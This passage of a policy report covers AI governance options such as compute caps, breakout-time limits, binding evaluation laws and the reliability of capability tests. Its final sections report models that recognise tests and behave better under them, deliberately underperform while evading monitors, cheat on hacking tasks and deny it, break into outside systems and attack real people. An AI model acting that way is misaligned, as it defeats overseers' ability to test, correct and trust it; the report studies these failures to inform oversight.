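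MIRI found this weakness in its own draft treaty. The original text limited unregistered groups of chips by computing power alone, and its rule against linking such groups is hard to enforce when nobody has to declare them. MIRI simulated such networks in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and added the limit on memory. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of tens of thousands of sites, so somebody would probably reveal the operation. These estimates apply to current training methods, so the limit may need to tighten as the methods improve. They also rely on a simulator that extrapolates to networks larger than any that researchers have tried.

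Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger one, weakens a cap differently. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation lets developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't take them beyond the best teacher available. The draft treaty would leave existing models in use, including some trained with hundreds of times more compute than its cap allows, and their students could be small enough to be legal. Aguirre's rule of counting the teacher's compute as well would solve this in principle, but an inspector would still have to establish where the training data came from. Scher points out that public information often doesn't show whether a model learned from another one.

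### AI that does AI research

Every rate in the table describes progress made mostly by human researchers. If AI systems take over that work, methods could improve much faster, and a ban on research would have to cover AI systems as well as people. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and hard to detect, especially small ones, but inspectors could monitor them closely without the legal and moral objections to monitoring people.

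A compute cap might lose its force within months if automated researchers could find better methods by thought and small experiments alone. If they had to test their ideas in large training runs, the cap would hold them back too. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho leans towards the second view but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year at about 15%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, which is otherwise hopeful about technical controls, warns that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins once AI can rapidly invent algorithms. Barnett proposes stopping developers from training such a system at all, which makes the date of a cap as important as its level.

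Barnett also rates how hard each change would be to undo. He considers algorithmic progress, new kinds of model, longer inference and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He rates distributed training, the scattering of chips and the failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse, and tampering with monitoring equipment, company lobbying and a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible. These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern makes sense, since a government can change its mind about inspections but nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have read. Because he sees no clear warning before a point of no return, he wants governments to begin now with cheaper steps, such as tracking chips and keeping their manufacture concentrated.

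### A limit defined by breakout time

A proposal that circulated in September 2026 would replace a fixed cap with adjustable limits. It is modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. The authorities would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the AI systems the rules allow to a gravely dangerous one. They would set the limits so that this *breakout time* was at least two to three years, and tighten them whenever it shrank.

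Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train with current methods and that the largest cluster a cheat could hide runs at 10^19 FLOP/s. Training would take about three years. If somebody then published a method ten times as efficient, training would take less than four months. To restore the original margin, the authorities would have to shrink the largest cluster that could escape notice to a tenth of its size. They might also order companies to destroy their strongest models, so that a cheat had a weaker starting point.

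This measures whether a government would have time to react, which is what it cares about. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar idea in a mathematical model of a pause between two rival powers. As chips accumulate during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the two sides can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

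But breakout time is much harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. Inspectors knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required, while nobody knows how much more compute or ingenuity it would take to get from a current model to a catastrophic one. The proposal allows for this by aiming for a breakout time of three years in the hope of getting at least one. It also relies on countries proving to rivals that they have deleted every copy of a model, which Barnett considers an unsolved problem. Companies would also face a limit that could tighten suddenly because of a discovery elsewhere. Developers need to know in advance what triggers a hard guardrail, so the authorities would have to publish how they calculate breakout time and turn each result into a definite cap.

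### The jump when a cap ends

Even a cap that works may cause problems once it is lifted. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes this worry, known in the field as *overhang*. If chips keep improving during a pause, developers can train far larger models as soon as it ends, and capabilities may jump to where they would have been without the pause. At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, a two-year freeze could leave room for a 25-fold increase in a single step. Safety researchers would lose the chance to study the models in between. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive now. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that he lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

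The size of the jump depends partly on whether companies would keep buying chips for training runs that the law forbids. They would buy fewer, but demand for running existing models would keep the factories producing. Historical evidence is limited. The post on overhang looked for a similar jump in other technologies and found none. Readers then suggested warships, and naval tonnage figures did seem to show a jump for the United States between the world wars, though not for most other great powers. The American case is awkward for supporters of a cap because Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as the precedent for theirs.

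The best answer is to raise the cap in steps, as Finke envisages. If the cap rose fivefold a year, the largest training runs would grow as fast as they did before it, but from a later start. Officials would have to raise it more slowly if methods had also improved in the meantime, because each run would achieve more with the same compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also treats whether a cap is lifted suddenly or gradually as one of the factors that determine how serious the problem is.

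A cap can be lifted gradually only if someone still has the power to enforce the intermediate limits. If a treaty collapses or a court strikes down a law, the whole cap may end at once, and developers will have had time to prepare. Finke sees the same danger in a fixed expiry date, because companies that expect no renewal can use the final months to prepare to expand.

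## Laws and bills that make capability tests binding

A compute cap stops a training run before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Governments can instead let developers train their models, have them tested, and hold back any that prove too dangerous. A *binding evaluation regime* is a law that requires a developer to submit a model for evaluation and under which the result can restrict the model's development or release. Better training methods weaken this approach less than they weaken a cap, because a test measures what a model can do regardless of how much compute was used to train it. However, officials have to wait until the model exists and then rely on the tests.

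Anyone drafting such a law must decide which models it covers, who tests them, what the testers look for, when they test, and what happens after a bad result. If the law makes testing compulsory but requires only that the developer publish the results, a developer could publish a tester's finding that a new model can coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus, then release the model the next day. The timing of tests also matters, since a rule that applies only at release would miss a model like OpenAI's research prototype.

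### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

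Such duties help outsiders learn about a dangerous model, and a state can punish a developer that conceals one, but the duties don't keep the model off the market.

The sponsors of the three laws want more than this. On September 3, 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading developers to agree among themselves to slow down, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They said such an agreement would not replace government action. California may also go further. In November it published recommendations for baseline safety standards that the state itself would set. These are still proposals, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers.

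### Voluntary federal tests and the June export controls

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI that called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test before release how well frontier models can attack computer systems. Charlie Bullock, a legal analyst writing for Lawfare, calls this a remarkable shift for an administration that had spent months dismissing such risks. Senior officials had considered a mandatory system like the Food and Drug Administration's. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model. Because the programme is voluntary, a company can decline to take part, and it can still release a model that does badly. The tests cover only hacking, so they would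 not detect a model that was good at designing pathogens.

Later that month, the government did force a frontier model offline, using a law written for other purposes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that let users find and exploit software flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of June.

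An outsider imposed this stop on Anthropic because of what researchers had found in a model, but it was not a hard guardrail, since no published rule specified which finding would trigger it. The episode weakens the argument that a company is safer from government interference without a new law. A statute could at least specify what evidence would lead to a suspension, how long it could last and where developers could appeal.

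### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already lets officials evaluate a general-purpose model and take it off the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant it. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

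The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can restrict the model's sale or order a recall. The Next Web, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

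A developer can release a model without the Commission's permission once it has met its own duties, and the Commission then has to find grounds to intervene. The Act lets the Commission demand safeguards when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, but it sets no score that a model must reach. This power is enough to impose a binding limit, but without a set score, a company could dispute almost any decision the Commission made.

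The agent incidents of 2026 may show how far these powers reach. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can recall a model on sale but can't use the Act against one that breaks out of a laboratory before its release.

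### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make federal testing compulsory for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the US Senate in September 2025. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would have to set up a testing programme, including classified tests and attempts by experts as skilled as real attackers to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request.

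The bill would bar anyone from releasing a covered system, or publishing its weights, without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. But a developer complies by taking part in the testing and supplying information, and the bill sets no pass mark. If the testers concluded that a model was likely to escape human control, they would give the developer a formal report, and the developer could release the model anyway. The bill also doesn't require the developer to wait for the testers to finish before releasing the model.

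The bill sets no pass mark because its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The department would also prepare options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

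The definitions are also better suited to research than to enforcement. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200. This breadth does little harm while officials are only collecting data, but if Congress later banned every model that had shown loss of control in this sense, the ban would apply to all models.

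Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A broader draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes an evaluation programme of the same name. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing the summer's hacking incidents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

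### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan first proposed a law based mostly on disclosure, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that it would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI safety body, a firm legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The center's standards would have remained voluntary.

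On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a stronger bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers are grouped into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
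| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Retain a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

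Because a developer must meet both tests to enter a higher tier, a laboratory with little revenue could avoid the main duties. If it spent $15 billion from investors on a model for its own use, it would still be in the lowest tier as long as its revenue, and that of any affiliated companies, stayed below $50 million. Such a laboratory might be especially worrying because it would have no customers to notice a problem.

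The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, which must meet minimum requirements that a new Commerce Department official would set. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The framework and safeguards pass if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test closely resembles the comparison of *p* × *H* with *B*, and it could permit a great deal of danger. For example, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

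A company would choose and presumably pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

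A poor assessment would stop a model only if the Commerce Secretary acted on it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier who finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

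The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The Hugging Face breach was an autonomous cyberattack, but its damage was far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to show that the same models could foreseeably do much worse. The order could have covered the research prototype, because the bill extends to internal use. But the Secretary might have had to withdraw the order once OpenAI shut the prototype down, because it must end when the risk has passed.

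The power would also be useless if the government learned of an incident too late, so the bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including any loss of control of a frontier model. Failure to report carries fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the incident on record 29 days before it notified Australia. Under the bill, a delay that long could bring fines of up to $29 million per violation if the deadline fell on the first day, though the required report would go to the US government rather than Australia's.

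The bill's definition of a frontier model is likely to weaken over time. It counts later training along with the original run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting up the work. But officials can only raise the threshold, even though they must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer two years from now could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP and fall outside the law. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a lower threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

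LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. The bill's sponsors were still promoting it in September.

### The kill switch bill

Also on July 23, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that deals only with emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch" to shut the model down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model. Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Lieu was still campaigning for the bill in September, but it had not become law.

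The bill would not require a test before release. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so developers would not know the exact trigger until the agency had written its rules. Models whose weights anyone can download would be a hard case for the agency, because a developer can switch off its own servers but not copies that other people run. If the rules required a switch that worked on every copy, they would in effect forbid publishing the weights of any covered model.

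The two July bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill would give a similar power to Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act's clause might also prevent a repeat of the June export controls, unless the government could justify them on other grounds.

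### The Senate negotiations and Cantwell's framework

In September 2026, Reuters reported on a Senate draft that might go further than any of these bills. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

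A duty of care alone works much like liability and would not stop a release. The power to block a release would make the law a hard guardrail if the text defined "unsafe". But the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Cruz described the talks as covering biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not cover agents that escape from a test environment and hack other companies.

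Another dispute was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of "independent judges". Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and don't depend on testing fees, but they answer to politicians who may want a particular result. By September 29, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election.

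Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the framework as six points without legislative text. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would then evaluate the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that national security experts test whether models help with biological and nuclear weapons, and that outside specialists test whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

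Continuous testing would help because a model can become more dangerous after release, when its developer adds tools or lets it run for longer. But Cantwell has not specified what would happen to a model that failed the tests. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, which could punish a developer without stopping its model. The framework became more important in November, when Democrats won the Senate, putting Cantwell in line to chair the committee.

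Later that month, three House members published another plan, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bureau of AI complained that the emergency powers being discussed in California and Congress that week lacked defined triggers and tested shutdown procedures. A company that has never rehearsed a shutdown may not realize that turning off its model would also disrupt a hospital's records or a bank's fraud checks.

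### Which instruments can stop a model

The EU AI Act is the only law in force that combines an evaluation with a power to stop a model. Of the American bills with a published text, the FRONTIER Act could stop a model that was dangerous enough, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could stop a developer only if it refused to cooperate. The kill switch bill provides for a stop but does not require an evaluation.

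| Instrument | Models covered | Who tests | What testers look for | Stage | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | The largest models; above 10^26 FLOP in California | Mainly the developer | Catastrophic risks | Mainly before release | Disclosure; fines for breaking the rules; no stop |
| White House order | Frontier models whose developers agree | Programme led by the National Security Agency | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing binding |
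| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Developer; the Commission or its experts | Systemic risks | Before and after release | Restriction, recall or fine |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Above 10^26 FLOP | Department of Energy | Loss of control, weapons use, deception and other harms | Developer must be taking part before release | A report; no stop for a developer that cooperates |
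| June House draft | Models from developers with revenue above $500 million | Mainly the developer | Catastrophic risks | Before release and during internal use | Disclosure; fines for breaking the rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP, with duties by size of developer | Developer, auditor and licensed verifier | Catastrophic risks | Development, internal use and release | Temporary stop if the risk is imminent |
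| Kill switch bill | For the cybersecurity agency to decide | No required test | Loss of control and other emergencies | While the model is running | Shutdown order |
| Senate draft, as reported | The most advanced models | In dispute | Catastrophic risks | Before release | Government could block release |
| Cantwell's framework | Frontier models | Government and outside testers | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Continuous | Undecided |

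None of the American measures would generally require developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. The Senate draft might come closest, depending on its text. Under the others, officials would have to notice a danger and then act, so a model would stay in use if they were slow or reluctant. Under a licensing system, a model would stay off the market until someone approved it. That is safer if the tests are good, but it lets a slow official hold up a harmless model. Supporters of the bill to outlaw superintelligence would not rely on officials in either system.

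### One national rule or stronger state laws

Most federal proposals that could win Republican support would also override, or *preempt*, some state laws, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders considered trying again that November. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the White House then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department on December 11 to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and threatening some states with the loss of broadband money.

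The case for one national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so it can't easily build a separate version for each state. It would probably follow the strictest law, which would let one state legislature set policy for the whole country. States also lack the federal government's classified knowledge about weapons. OpenAI has proposed a compromise it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a federal statute, as Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

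Opponents of the June draft fear that it would replace existing rules with weaker ones. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said that it would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), the group and others asked the Senate for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stronger rules. Those terms would protect the state laws, but companies would still face differing requirements, and avoiding these is much of what they hope to gain from a federal law.

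The June draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not from regulating what happens once a developer deploys it. A state compute cap would clearly have been illegal, but a state law forbidding the release of a model that failed a test might have survived, because release is arguably part of deployment. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them, while the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the state laws.

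The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower in subject, but its official summary mentions no end date. The clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. The summary names the three state laws as targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing duties would remain. The list of barred duties does not include a direct power to block a dangerous model. A state might therefore argue that it could still require a licence even though it could no longer require an audit, and a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow that.

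The FRONTIER Act offers people who want binding limits something in return for preemption, because an emergency order could impose limits that the state disclosure laws can't. A three-year ban on state rules for development would be harder to justify, since methods could improve a great deal in that time and states would have to leave any new danger to Congress. Even the Republican leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act, as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*.

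The value of this exchange to the states also depends on who is president. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sue a developer over a missing report or audit, but only the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at will, could order the developer to stop. If the president regarded catastrophic risk as a hoax, the Secretary might never issue an order, and the states would have given up some of their own powers in return for a federal power that was never used.

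## Whether capability tests are reliable enough to block a model

An official who wants to block a model needs evidence that it is dangerous, and under a law that requires tests, much of that evidence would come from the results. Researchers can learn from an imperfect test, but a test that can legally block a model must be reliable enough that a pass means the remaining risk is acceptable and a fail means the danger is real. The test can err by giving a *false pass*, which lets a dangerous model through, or a *false alarm*, which blocks a model that would have done no serious harm.

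### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on the test's two error rates and on how many of the models are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, testers examine 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test has a false-pass rate of 25%, so 5 of the dangerous models pass and 15 fail. It has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so 98 of the 980 harmless models fail and 882 pass. Of the 887 models that pass, 5 are dangerous, or about 0.6%. Of the 113 that fail, 98 are harmless.

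In general, if *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *f* the false-pass rate and *a* the false-alarm rate:

chance that a model that passes is dangerous = *d* × *f* ÷ (*d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *a*))

The table uses invented numbers throughout and keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Share of models that are dangerous | False-pass rate | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Chance that a model that fails is dangerous |
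|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 40% | 25% | 16% | 83% |
| 2% | 75% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 40% | 75% | 36% | 63% |

The share of dangerous models probably rises as models become more capable, so a pass becomes less reassuring even if the test stays the same. In the bottom row, a pass lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 40% to 36%, which hardly justifies running the test. Allowing developers to retest a model would make a pass even less reassuring. A dangerous model submitted four times to a test with a 25% false-pass rate would have a 68% chance of passing at least once, if the attempts were independent.

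Nobody knows the real rates, because there are few frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe that would expose a false pass. A drug regulator, by contrast, can compare its decisions with what later happens to thousands of patients. Even 0.6% might be far too high if one failure could kill millions of people, so some proposals would set a legal maximum for estimated risk.

### Models that recognise a test

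A capability test measures what a model can do, and an alignment test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model that recognises that it is being tested could distort a capability test by hiding an ability, or an alignment test by behaving better than usual.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2026 on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, but that figure comes from Anthropic's own analysis, so the two numbers don't measure a trend.

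A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it could believe it and still act as it would anywhere else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same either way. The 96% figure measures only awareness, so even a perfectly invariant model could produce it. But it means the model may have behaved well in the test either because it usually does or because it thought it might be in a test. These explanations are hard to separate because only 4% of the cases show how the model behaves when the thought of a test doesn't come up.

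Anthropic's own measure uses signals from inside the model as well as its written output. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. This seems to be direct evidence against invariance, though cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

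*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester who revealed the test in this way would therefore have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap.

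The evidence on hidden abilities is weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade the company's monitors that read its written reasoning, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. This shows that the model can hide an ability when told to, but it is little evidence of whether the model would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although that finding also comes from tests.

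Specialists have already disagreed about how to interpret such results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 more aggressive than any other model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. A judge hearing an appeal against a blocking order would face the same question with much less expertise.

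### What a fail shows

A test in which a model succeeds is harder to dismiss than one in which it fails. A model can deliberately do badly on a hacking test, but it can't break into a well-defended network without the skill to do so.

Models can cheat on capability tests. AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on hacking tasks and found it in all five (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of the models did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut may get a high score without having the skill the test was meant to measure, which could cause a false alarm. But the cheating itself can be more alarming than the skill being tested, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

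Developers may also argue that a model misbehaved only because it thought nobody real would suffer. AISI investigated this defence after one of its tests in July, in which Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, a regulator shouldn't dismiss a failure as a false alarm merely because the model had called the situation a test.

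### How quickly results go out of date

AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model's ability had doubled, but the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that every earlier model had failed to complete. A certificate issued to "Claude Mythos Preview" could therefore have gone out of date even though the product's name stayed the same.

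AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the totals at 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last much longer.

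The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both of these conditions could lead a regulator to overestimate the danger to a real company. Neither explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, unless the setup error helped only the newer models.

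The success rate jumped from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so officials who cleared the first model would have had no warning from the test about the second. Now that two models have reached 100%, the test can't measure how much stronger the next one is, except perhaps by how quickly it finishes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

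Different testers can also reach different answers about the same model. Irregular, a private security firm, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, lists no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network every time, though AISI described it as its hardest yet. The two findings may be compatible, because the targets differed and AISI's setup error may have affected its result. But OpenAI's definition of "Critical" hacking ability depends on attacks against hardened systems. If a law copied that wording, GPT-6 Astra's legality might depend on whose network the authorities chose.

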